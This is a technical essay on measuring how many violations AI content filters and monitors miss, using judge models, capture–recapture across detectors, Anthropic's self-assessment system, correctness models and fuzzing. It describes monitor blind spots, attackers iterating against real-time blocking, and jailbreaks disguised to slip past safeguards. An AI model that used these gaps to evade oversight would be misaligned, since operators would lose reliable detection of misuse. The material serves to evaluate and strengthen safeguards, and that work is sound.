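A judge model could label all 995,000 passed requests for much less than human review would cost. However, nearly all of them are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistakes. Suppose 800 of the requests are real misses, and the judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless requests. It would flag about 10,660 requests, of which only 720 are real misses. Counting every flagged request as a miss would put the filter's estimated recall at 25%, when its true recall is 82%.

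A judge can also miss most failures. The judge in *Catching One in Five* had a recall of about 20%, so if it raised no false alarms, the true failure rate would be about five times the rate it reported. If it reported no failures, setting an upper limit on the true rate would require independent human labels.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also works for a judge if the share of requests the judge flags replaces the trigger rate and the judge's error rates replace the filter's. In the example, the judge flags 1.0716% of the passed requests, so the formula gives (1.0716% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.08%, which matches the true count of 800 misses.

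As in the HIV survey, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. A team has to measure that rate on a calibration set, a set of items that people have labelled. If the judge flags 20 of 2,000 harmless requests, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.65% to 1.5%. At 0.65%, the formula gives about 4,700 misses, and above 1.07% it gives a negative number.

The judge's recall matters much less here. If it were 85% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 800 to about 850. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to allocate calibration labels that narrows the confidence interval. When violations are this rare, most of the labels should go to harmless requests.

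Real calibration sets can be far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 9%, which is far too wide a range for estimating something that occurs once in a thousand requests.

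The correction also assumes that the judge does better than guessing, meaning that its recall is higher than its false-alarm rate (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). If the judge is only slightly better than guessing, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample behaviour by assuming that the calibration set is independent of the items under study.

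The assumption most likely to fail for filters is that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set and the passed traffic. The violations in passed traffic are ones the filter missed, so they are probably harder for the judge to detect too. If a team measures the judge's recall on known attacks or past triggers, that figure will then be higher than its recall on the passed traffic, and the corrected number of misses will be too low.

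Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption. It starts from a random sample that people have labelled and uses the judge only to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the rest of the traffic. In the version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls PPI++, the formula is:

share violating = share violating in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's hit rate in the rest − judge's hit rate in the sample)

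The analyst chooses the factor λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A λ of zero ignores the judge. In the near-threshold group, people found violations in 4% of the 1,000 sampled requests. If the judge flags 5.5% of those requests but only 5% of the other 19,000, the sample probably had a slightly higher rate of violations than the group as a whole. With a λ of 0.6, the estimate becomes 4% − 0.6 × (5.5% − 5%), or 3.7%, which is 740 misses instead of 800. If the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% in this group, the interval is also about a third narrower than it would be without the judge.

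The method stays unbiased in large samples even with a poor judge, as long as the labelled items are a random sample of the traffic being measured. A Rogan–Gladen calibration is easier to reuse because it can come from other traffic if the judge's error rates are the same there. Neither method helps much with the low-score group. If the labelled sample from that group contains no violations, the judge's hits can't correlate with the labels, so the best λ is zero and the estimate stays at zero misses.

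A judge is more useful for choosing which requests people should review. If reviewers label a random 1,000 of its 10,660 hits, they will find about 68 violating requests, which implies about 720 misses among all the hits (interval roughly 570 to 900). The false hits then take up reviewers' time but don't distort the estimate. The 984,000 requests that neither the filter nor the judge flagged still need their own sample and a rule-of-three limit, unless the analyst makes an assumption about how the two detectors' misses overlap.

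### When reviewers disagree

All these methods treat the human label as correct, although two careful people can read the same policy differently. Suppose two reviewers independently label the 1,000 near-threshold requests. One marks 40 as violating and the other marks 50, with 30 in common. They agree on 97% of the requests, but nearly all of that agreement is on requests that neither marked. They agree on only 30 of the 60 requests that at least one of them marked.

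The disagreement affects the result about as much as sampling error does. Counting only the 30 misses that both reviewers found gives 600 misses in the group and a recall of 86%. Counting all 60 that either reviewer found gives 1,200 misses and a recall of 75%. A third reviewer can settle the disputed cases, ideally with written reasons, and the analyst should report the range as well as the settled figure. If most disputes concern one clause of the policy, it makes sense to rewrite that clause, because the filter's developers have probably had to guess at its meaning too.

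Reviewers also make plain mistakes, which distort the estimate most in the low-score group. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless request in 1,000 as a violation will on average do so twice among the 2,000, which adds 975 misses to the estimate after weighting. A second reviewer should check every violation found in that group. Checking only those can lower the estimate but never raise it, so the second reviewer should also reread a random share of the requests that the first one marked harmless.

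An operator can measure how many violations reviewers overlook by slipping requests with known labels into their queue. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the violating ones and find no violations in a sample of 2,000, the upper limit of 1,460 misses should be divided by 0.8, which raises it to about 1,830.

### Offline and online figures

Companies more often publish recall on a test set than on live traffic, partly because a test set lets them label every item, whatever the filter decided. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had designed to break its policy, and a judge model graded each image by the consensus of ten judgements. The judge graded 685 images as violating, and the prompt and image filters together caught 658 of them (96%). In thinking mode, where the model reasons before producing an image, the filters caught 406 of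 464 (87.5%).

These figures are free of verification bias, but their accuracy depends on the judge. Taking ten judgements reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the judge and the filters miss the same kind of image, it isn't counted as a violation, and the recall estimate is too high. The thinking-mode figure also comes from repeated runs of the same prompts, so its 464 images provide less independent evidence than 464 images from different prompts would. OpenAI says the test doesn't reflect what ordinary users ask for.

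In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which summarizes a model's data, training and performance, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card separates offline evaluation, which uses images with known labels, from online evaluation, and has a section on understanding online precision. Offline and online precision can differ widely because, as with Uber's filter, precision falls when violations are rarer in live traffic than in the test set.

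For the online evaluation, OpenAI ran the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the company estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The company also estimated that its flags were about twice as likely to be right, which follows because finding the same number in 52% as many flags means 1.9 times the precision. The comparison doesn't show either tool's recall, because the result could be the same whether both tools found half of the abusive images or nearly all of them.

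Early users of the classifier reported figures that look comparable but measure different things. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is close to the classifier's precision above a high threshold, but it doesn't count correct flags on known material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's ban rules as well as the classifier's accuracy.

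In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of violating images tagged as showing Black children in offline tests, and 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other reported racial groups. Overall recall therefore depends on the mix of violating images. If images tagged as showing Black children made up a tenth of them and recall on the rest were 88%, overall recall would be 85%. On a service where they made up four tenths, the same classifier would catch 77%.

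## Estimating misses with a second detector

Random sampling finds misses slowly because reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless requests. A second detector, such as a judge model or another company's filter, finds them faster. The analyst runs it over the same traffic, and reviewers read the requests that it flagged but the original filter passed. Each violating request among them is a miss.

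Comparing two detectors doesn't reveal the requests that both miss, so the number of misses found this way is a minimum. Estimating the total requires an assumption about whether the two detectors tend to miss the same requests.

### Recall relative to another detector

In the invented month, the filter caught 3,600 violating requests. Suppose a second detector checks the same million requests, and reviewers confirm that 3,000 of its flags are correct. The filter also caught 2,700 of those requests and missed the other 300.

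relative recall = caught by both / caught by the second detector = 2,700 / 3,000 = 90%

This figure is the filter's recall on violations that the second detector can recognise. It equals the filter's true recall only if the filter does equally well on the violations that the second detector misses. The estimate from the random sample, which doesn't depend on any detector, was 82%.

Relative recall also depends on the second detector's threshold. A detector set to flag only blatant violations will raise the filter's relative recall, because the filter probably catches most of those too. Two filters' figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same second detector, at the same threshold and on the same traffic.

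Reviewers have to remove the second detector's false alarms before anyone calculates relative recall. Suppose the detector flagged 4,500 requests, and the filter had also flagged 2,750 of them. Using the raw flags would give a relative recall of 2,750 / 4,500, or 61%. If 1,500 of the detector's flags were mistakes, including 50 on requests that the filter had also flagged wrongly, the corrected figure would be 2,700 / 3,000, or 90%. The review takes fairly little work because reviewers have already read the 2,750 requests that both flagged, which leaves only 1,750 to check.

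Blocking can distort the overlap between the two detectors. If the filter blocks a request before the model answers, a second detector that reads responses has nothing to examine, so the request will look like one only the filter could catch. The analyst can avoid this by giving both detectors only the requests, or by using traffic from a period when the filter ran without blocking.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

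*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second detector of this kind, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how high a priority it is for human review, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

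The method needs little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and can reuse the stored computations. A separate judge model would have to read everything again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate safety models.

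To measure recall, Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier, a model prompted to judge conversations. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both percentages are relative recall, and the gap between them shows how much relative recall depends on which violations the reference set includes.

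The true recall could be higher or lower than 78%. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 80% of all violating conversations and makes no false alarms. Self-assessment then catches 78% of those, or 62.4% of the total. Based on this comparison alone, its true recall could be anywhere from 62.4%, if it catches none of the remaining 20%, to 82.4%, if it catches all of them.

The way Anthropic trained the system makes the lower part of the range more plausible. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to assess conversations from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then from simulated cases in which its score depended partly on matching that model's priorities. Claude is therefore likely to miss the kinds of harm that Mythos Preview misses. A reference classifier built on Mythos Preview would miss them too, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

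The system seems to recognise harms that were missing from its training examples. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on those harms barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. In a test of four models, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. A service that switches to a smaller model to save money could therefore weaken its second detector, even if it keeps the detector's instructions the same.

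Because violations are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1% probably means most flagged conversations are harmless. Anthropic reduces review work by grouping flags by organisation every night and sending its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in a day.

Self-assessment is less useful for blocking attacks in real time. 凤凰网 reports that using it this way cut the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts it blocked and try variations. Attackers get no such feedback when it runs in the background.

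O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, warns that a prompt that has misled Claude into giving a harmful answer may also mislead it when it assesses that answer. A small separate filter picks up less of the conversation's context, but a prompt that misleads Claude will not necessarily mislead the filter. O’Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and separate filters.

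Self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. In one case described by 凤凰网, it detected more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate online romance and investment scams.

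These finds show that the other methods had serious gaps, but they don't give a miss rate for the whole service. Analysts should calculate recall both by request and by account, because one customer can greatly affect the numbers. If a filter had missed only the customer in the first case and caught another 100,000 violations spread over thousands of accounts, its recall would be about 50% by request and well above 99% by account.

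### General models and specialised filters

A second detector is most useful if it recognises violations that the filter doesn't. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested whether general language models recognise violations that specialised filters miss. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, which are harmless, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are versions of those prompts disguised to get around a model's safeguards. The general models received only a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

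The table gives the share of harmful plain prompts that six of the systems detected in five of the 11 categories. Each category has about 30 such prompts, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

| Category | LLM Guard | Prompt Guard | Lakera | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 0% | 7% | 90% | 80% | 97% | 100% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 0% | 0% | 63% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
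| Harassment and discrimination | 0% | 0% | 50% | 57% | 97% | 100% |
| Disinformation | 0% | 3% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 70% |
| Expert advice | 0% | 0% | 43% | 47% | 30% | 20% |

The first four systems are specialised filters. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard scored near zero partly because they mainly check for signs of a jailbreak, and a plain harmful question contains none. Lakera and Llama Guard are fairer comparisons. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, GPT-4's detection rate was 30 to 37 percentage points higher than theirs.

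The paper appeared in July 2025, and the general models it tested are far behind those of late 2026. The filters have probably changed too, and the benchmark didn't include the in-house filters of companies such as Anthropic. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products. The broader finding, that more capable models recognise more kinds of harm, is consistent with Anthropic's 2026 results for models of different sizes.

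Even in 2025, the general models weren't better in every category. All six that received the simple instruction detected 30% or less of the harmful requests for expert advice, fewer than Lakera or Llama Guard did. DeepSeek V3 detected about one in 30, so an analyst who used it to check Lakera's filter would have learned almost nothing about misses in that category. The models may have applied a different definition of "harmful" than the benchmark's creators did, so a second detector should receive the written policy, not just a general instruction.

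False alarms also varied widely. GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of harmless plain prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 11.5%.

BELLS also partly answers O'Shei's concern. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered questions that they correctly classified as harmful when asked separately. This happened with up to 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. A model that fails to refuse may therefore still be able to recognise the harm. But the result may not carry over fully to self-assessment, which happens in the same conversation as the misleading prompt, because the models in BELLS classified each prompt in a separate test.

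### The capture–recapture estimate

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a later catch are marked. If a tenth are marked, the first catch probably included about a tenth of all the fish. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the total number of violating requests from the overlap between what two detectors flag.

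Let *N* be the unknown number of violating requests. The filter catches *n*₁ of them, the second detector catches *n*₂, and both catch *m*. If the detectors work independently, the filter catches the same share of the second detector's finds as it does of all violating requests:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*

Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 3,600 × 3,000 / 2,700 = 4,000

| | Second detector caught | Second detector missed | Total |
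|---|---|---|---|
| Filter caught | 2,700 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Filter missed | 300 | 100 (estimated) | 400 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Reviewers confirmed 3,900 violating requests, and the formula adds an estimated 100 that neither detector caught. The filter's estimated recall is therefore 3,600 / 4,000, or 90%, the same as its relative recall. Capture–recapture doesn't provide a better measure of recall, because it assumes that relative recall is the true recall and uses it to calculate the total number of violations.

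As with relative recall, the analyst should remove false alarms first. Different detectors' false alarms often fall on different requests, so they add to *n*₁ and *n*₂ but hardly at all to *m*. This month's raw flags (5,000 and 4,500, with 2,750 in common) would give an estimate of about 8,200 violating requests.

The usual formula for the standard error is:

standard error = √[*n*₁*n*₂(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / *m*³]

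Here the standard error is about 12, so the 95% interval runs from about 3,976 to 4,024. Random sampling, however, suggested a total of 4,400. Sampling error doesn't easily explain the difference, because even the low end of the range for misses near the threshold, 590, would put the total at 4,190, which is still above the interval. The narrow interval covers only chance variation and is valid only if the detectors are independent.

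### Shared blind spots

A shared blind spot can explain the whole shortfall. Suppose the month really had 4,400 violating requests, 4,000 in languages that both detectors handle well and 400 in a language where both miss every violation. Of the 4,000, the filter catches 90% and the second detector catches 75%, independently of each other.

The filter's total is then 3,600, the second detector's is 3,000 and the overlap is 75% of 3,600, or 2,700. These are the numbers in the table, and they would be the same if the blind spot contained 4,000 requests instead of 400. The overlap therefore contains no information about violations that neither detector can recognise.

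Most blind spots are less complete, with some violations merely harder for both detectors than others. In general, for large numbers of requests:

capture–recapture estimate ≈ *N* / (1 + *C* / (*r*₁*r*₂))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two detectors' true recalls, and *C* is the covariance between their chances of catching each request. *C* is positive if requests that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. In the example, *r*₁ is 81.8%, *r*₂ is 68.2% and *C* is about 0.056, so the estimate is about 4,400 / 1.1, or 4,000.

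Two filters often have a positive *C* because they were trained on the same public datasets or use related models. A second detector trained on the first one's verdicts is an especially poor choice, since it learns to pass the same requests.

*C* can also be negative. Some specialised filters in BELLS recognised elaborate jailbreaks well but missed plain harmful questions, and a detector with the opposite strengths would share few catches with them. If the two detectors in the invented month had shared only 2,250 catches, the estimate would have been 4,800, 400 too high. Together, detectors with different strengths find more misses, but the formula then overstates how many remain.

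If either detector catches every kind of violation at the same rate, *C* is zero and the estimate is right, even if the other detector's rate varies widely between kinds. A real detector is unlikely to meet this condition, but a random sample does, because every request in a group has the same chance of selection whatever it contains.

The analyst can therefore use the random sample to test whether the detectors are independent. In the previous section's sample, reviewers found 40 misses near the threshold. If the detectors were independent, the second one should have flagged 75% of these, or about 30. If it flagged only 15, the difference would be far too large to be chance, and would show that the second detector does much worse on requests that the filter missed.

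The same 15 also give a corrected estimate. If the second detector finds 15 of every 40 misses, the 300 it found imply 800 in total, and adding these to the 3,600 gives 4,400. The range is wide, roughly 550 to 1,300 misses, because the estimate is based on only 40 requests. The estimate also assumes that misses with low scores resemble those near the threshold, which can't be confirmed from the sample because reviewers found no misses in the low-score group.

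### Adding a third detector

A third detector can reveal that the first two share a blind spot, but only if it catches some of the violations in that blind spot. Suppose it catches half of the 4,000 ordinary violations and half of the 400 that the first two can't recognise, for a total of 2,200 correct flags. Of these, 1,950 are among the 3,900 violations that the first two found, and 250 are new.

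The analyst can treat the first two detectors as one. The third caught half of the violations they found. If it also caught half of those they missed, then they missed 500, because it found 250 new ones. The total is then 3,900 + 500, or 4,400.

Suppose instead that the third detector has the same blind spot and catches none of the 400. It makes 2,000 correct flags, 50 of them new, and the estimate stays at 4,000.

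| Detectors compared | Third sees into the blind spot | Third shares the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and second | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Filter and third | 4,400 | 4,000 |
| Second and third | 4,400 | 4,000 |
| First two combined, and third | 4,400 | 4,000 |

If the pairs give different estimates, at least one pair isn't independent. Even if they agree, as in the last column, all three detectors may be missing the same violations. Statistical models for three or more detectors can allow for some correlation between pairs, but they still need an assumption about the violations that no detector caught.

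It makes sense to choose a third detector that works differently from the others, rather than another classifier from a different supplier. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes one that it uses alongside traditional classifiers. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which lets it detect harm that is visible only across many requests, such as a click farm generating fake traffic. Anthropic gives the model a list of potential harms, but also instructs it to flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't describe exactly.

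Such a system could find violations that two request-level filters both miss. But it may flag a pattern of activity rather than a particular request. Before using its results in the formula, the analyst would have to trace each pattern back to its requests and check them individually, or apply all three detectors to accounts. If no single request in a click farm breaks the policy, only the account-level count can include it.

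### Traffic that nobody may read

All these methods require someone to confirm that flagged requests are violations, which is a problem when customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November 2026. It flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud. Such a system can find misuse that the provider couldn't look for before, but the flags alone don't show how much it misses.

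In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft train a separate model, called a correctness model, to predict whether each of a filter's verdicts is right. They run the filter on public datasets with known labels and record each input, the verdict and whether it was correct. The correctness model learns from these records what the filter's mistakes look like. It can then score verdicts on private traffic without anyone reading the requests.

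The researchers used 13 datasets covering harmful content, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, attempts to extract information and harmless prompts. To imitate the move to unfamiliar traffic, they built the correctness model from 12 datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this for each dataset. They studied the filters Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

Trusting every filter verdict would have been right only 58% to 69% of the time on these datasets. The table shows how many percentage points the best version of each method added to that figure. The strongest method gave GPT-5.4 ten examples of right and wrong verdicts and asked it to judge new ones.

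| Filter | Miss rate | GPT-5.4 with examples | Fine-tuned smaller model | Privacy-protected fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 59% | +25.8 | +14.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 46% | +11.2 | +8.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 49% | +13.6 | +6.8 | +3.1 |

The weakest filter gained the most, and results varied a lot between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, even the best method did better than trusting the filter on only six of the 13 datasets. An operator can't tell in advance whether its private traffic resembles the datasets where the method worked.

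The last column covers contracts under which even software may not read the text. Faulkner and colleagues removed personal information from each prompt and converted the rest into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. They kept only each number's sign and then added random noise. The correctness model received this fingerprint and the filter's verdict. It identified 21% of Granite Guardian's wrong verdicts, 14% of Qwen3Guard's and 29% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's. GPT-5.4, given the full text, identified between 57% and 73%, so the fingerprints protect privacy but lose most of the method's usefulness.

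Real traffic would be harder for every version, because wrong verdicts are much rarer there. If the invented month had 1,400 false alarms and 800 misses, 99.8% of the verdicts would be right. Most of the verdicts that a correctness model flagged as wrong would then be right, even if it flagged only a few percent of the right ones.

An analyst might avoid this problem by adding up probabilities instead of counting doubts. If the correctness model gives a verdict a 99% chance of being right, that verdict adds 0.01 to the expected number of errors. The sum over all passed requests estimates the misses only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a 99% score are right 99% of the time.

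None of the correctness models that Faulkner and colleagues tested was well calibrated. They grouped verdicts by score and compared the average score in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct. Even for the best combination of filter and correctness model, the typical gap was about 21 percentage points.

A gap far smaller than the typical 21 points would ruin an estimate for the whole service. With 800 misses among 995,000 passed requests, 99.92% of these verdicts are right. If the model's average score were 99%, less than one point too low, the sum would be 9,950 misses and the filter's estimated recall would fall from 82% to 27%. If the average score were 99.99%, the sum would be about 100 misses and estimated recall would be 97%. Scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low, so the total isn't necessarily off by 21 points. But they may not cancel, and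 scoring more traffic doesn't reduce the bias. Correcting it requires labels from the private traffic, which the operator lacks.

The scores are more useful for ranking. Faulkner and colleagues sorted the verdicts by score and accepted only the highest-scoring ones. With the best rankings, they could accept 24% to 36% of a filter's verdicts with at most one in ten of those wrong, although the filters were wrong on a third or more of all verdicts in the pooled test data. They suggest sending low-scoring verdicts to a stronger automated check where the contract permits it, and warn against reading the scores as estimates of accuracy in production.

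A ranking still can't give a miss rate. If a customer is willing to help, its staff could review a random sample and report only the counts, so that no text leaves the company. Suppose the filter passed 200,000 of the customer's requests and the staff found no violations in a random sample of 3,000 of them. By the rule of three, the filter probably missed no more than 200. The staff would need the provider's written policy and some test items with known labels, because the provider couldn't check their judgements. The upper limit of 200 would apply only to that customer, and customers with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

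## Testing the filter with systematically varied inputs

Random samples and second detectors find misses only among requests users have already sent. They reveal little about violations that are rare in the traffic, such as those in a language few customers write, and nothing about kinds nobody has tried. A team has to write its own inputs to learn about those, and it then knows before each test whether the filter should trigger.

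Software engineers automate this kind of testing. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of varied inputs and runs the software on each one to see whether it misbehaves. Böhme (2018) mentions in *STADS* that one Google system ran about 10 trillion such tests a day. For a filter, misbehaviour means a wrong verdict instead of a crash.

### A grid instead of code coverage

Fuzzers for ordinary software measure their progress by code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. Different inputs run different parts of a program, and an error in one line can't show up until a test runs that line. But a neural network performs almost the same operations on every input, only with different numbers, so a single test would bring code coverage close to 100% without showing which requests the filter misjudges.

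Filter testers therefore divide up the inputs instead of the code. They pick a few properties that might affect the verdict and make a grid with one cell for each combination. Policy category, language, format, length and position in the conversation are good ones to start with.

Such grids quickly become too large to fill. With 12 policy categories, 8 languages, 4 formats, 3 lengths and 3 positions, there are 3,456 cells, so 10,000 tests would put about three in each. A filter that passes all three tests in a cell could still have a miss rate there of up to 63%. Covering every pair of properties is more practical. Each of the 96 combinations of category and language would then get about 104 tests, and by the rule of three, a combination without failures would have a miss rate of at most about 3%. However, these tests may not reveal failures that occur only when three properties are combined,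 such as fraud in Hindi in a long document.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the policy side of a grid from more than 150 published policies, laws and industry standards. They used GPT-4o to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. Other language models then wrote statements, requests and conversations that violated each rule, and a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each violation. The table shows recall for five of the study's 19 filters in five of its areas. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

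| Filter | Messaging | Finance | GDPR | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% | 3% | 29% | 76% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 77% | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82% | 86% | 88% | 55% | 90% |
| Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

An average over all areas would hide most of these differences, as well as the fact that Llama Guard 4 did worse than the older Llama Guard 2 in four of the five areas. Some of the lowest figures probably reflect narrow policy coverage rather than poor detection. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company.

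The harmless counterparts are as important as the violations because recall doesn't count false alarms. WildGuard's recall on GDPR was 90%, apparently the highest in the table, but the F1 score that Kang and colleagues report for it, which combines precision and recall, implies that only about 53% of its triggers there were correct. Since they balanced safe and unsafe examples, a filter that flagged everything would have been right about half the time. Granite Guardian caught almost as many violations, and about 70% of its triggers were correct.

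The values on each axis should reflect how the filter works. Many filters can read only a limited amount of text, for example 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The length axis therefore needs values on both sides of the limit, and the position axis should place the violating part at different points in the text. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) added a set of long prompts for this purpose to their comparison of commercial filters, including one made by their company, Enkrypt AI. If a filter rejects long inputs without judging them, as Uber's does, the tester should record those rejections separately.

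### The testing loop

The loop starts with seeds, the inputs that the fuzzer will vary. The tester writes at least one violating and one harmless seed for every rule in the policy. The tester then adds cases from the logs with personal details removed, such as confirmed misses, false alarms and requests that scored near the threshold.

Seed prompts from a public benchmark may leave rules untested even when the subject matches. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected safety claims on three subjects, including self-harm and violence, from the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They compared these claims with 97 benchmark prompts on the same subjects. Prompts could in principle test 29 of the claims, but the benchmark had a relevant prompt for only 17.

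The fuzzer then produces variants of each seed, usually with a language model's help. It may reword or translate the seed, change its format or length, or place it in a different part of a conversation. Each variant belongs to a cell of the grid, so the fuzzer can target cells with few tests.

Next, someone has to check that the variant still means the same thing. If rewording removed the harmful part of a request, the filter should pass it. Moshood and colleagues made 1,836 variants of their prompts and looked for cases in which a model refused the original but complied with the variant. Automated classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 (6%) as cases where the variant kept its harmful intent and the model actually complied.

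A test of an input filter avoids half of that problem, because the filter's verdict is recorded and needs no interpretation. Reviewers still have to check whether the variants violate the policy. Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 variants of violating seeds, of which 100 have become harmless. The filter passes 95 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 that still violate the policy. Without the check, the filter's miss rate would appear to be 18.5% instead of 10%. Reviewers can save time by reading all 185 variants that passed and only a sample of those that triggered the filter.

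For each test, the tester records the seed, the change, the cell, the filter version, the score and the verdict. The tester can run an input filter without the main model, which is faster and avoids producing harmful answers. Some filters give different verdicts on the same input, so it makes sense to rerun each failed test a few times before counting it as a failure.

The tester then groups similar failures, because fifty rewordings of one missed request usually point to one weakness. A simple method is to group failures that involve the same policy rule, language and kind of change. A variant that reveals a new group becomes a seed for the next round, since similar variants may reveal more groups. On its own, this would concentrate the fuzzer's tests around known weaknesses, so the tester should reserve a share of each round for cells with few tests.

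### Consistency tests

Labelling thousands of variants takes a lot of human time. A consistency test, which software engineers call a metamorphic test, can find errors without labels. The tester changes an input in a way that preserves its meaning and checks whether the filter gives both versions the same verdict. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) describes the technique as a way around the oracle problem, which is the lack of a reliable source of correct answers to check results against.

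If the two verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong. For a violating input, the version that passed is a miss. For a harmless input, the version that triggered the filter is a false alarm. A tester who doesn't know which kind of input it is can still set a minimum for the filter's overall error rate:

share of wrong verdicts ≥ share of pairs that disagree / 2

If 100 of 2,000 pairs disagree, at least 100 of the 4,000 verdicts (2.5%) are wrong. The true share may be much higher, because the filter may have misjudged both versions in some of the pairs that agree, as a filter that passes everything would do with every pair it should block.

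The result depends on which changes the tester chooses. *MTTM* (2023), which applies the technique to text moderation software, requires each change to be realistic, clearly defined and preserve the meaning of the text. Its eleven kinds of change affect characters, words or whole sentences, and are based on a study of real users' messages, which makes it more likely that the failures also occur in live traffic. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) extends the idea to 21 ways of presenting a text as an image, none of which should alter the verdict.

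Some changes to an input preserve its meaning only under certain conditions. For example, moving a request later in a conversation can change its meaning, because the earlier messages may give it a legitimate purpose or reveal a harmful one. To test the effect of position alone, the tester has to keep the surrounding messages neutral.

Comparing scores gives more information than comparing verdicts. With a threshold of 0.5, a rewording that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the verdict unchanged, although it affects the filter far more than one that changes the verdict by lowering the score from 0.51 to 0.49. A tester who ranks pairs of wordings by the size of the score change will find the more serious weaknesses first. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) compares scores for filters that check a model's responses. It generates a set of paraphrases of each response and measures how consistently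 a filter scores them. According to the paper, developers train these filters on labelled examples without anything to make paraphrases score alike.

Consistency tests can't detect a filter that reacts only to a request's topic, because rewording the request doesn't change its topic. Detecting this weakness requires pairs of inputs that differ slightly but should get different verdicts, such as the violations and harmless counterparts in POLY-GUARD.

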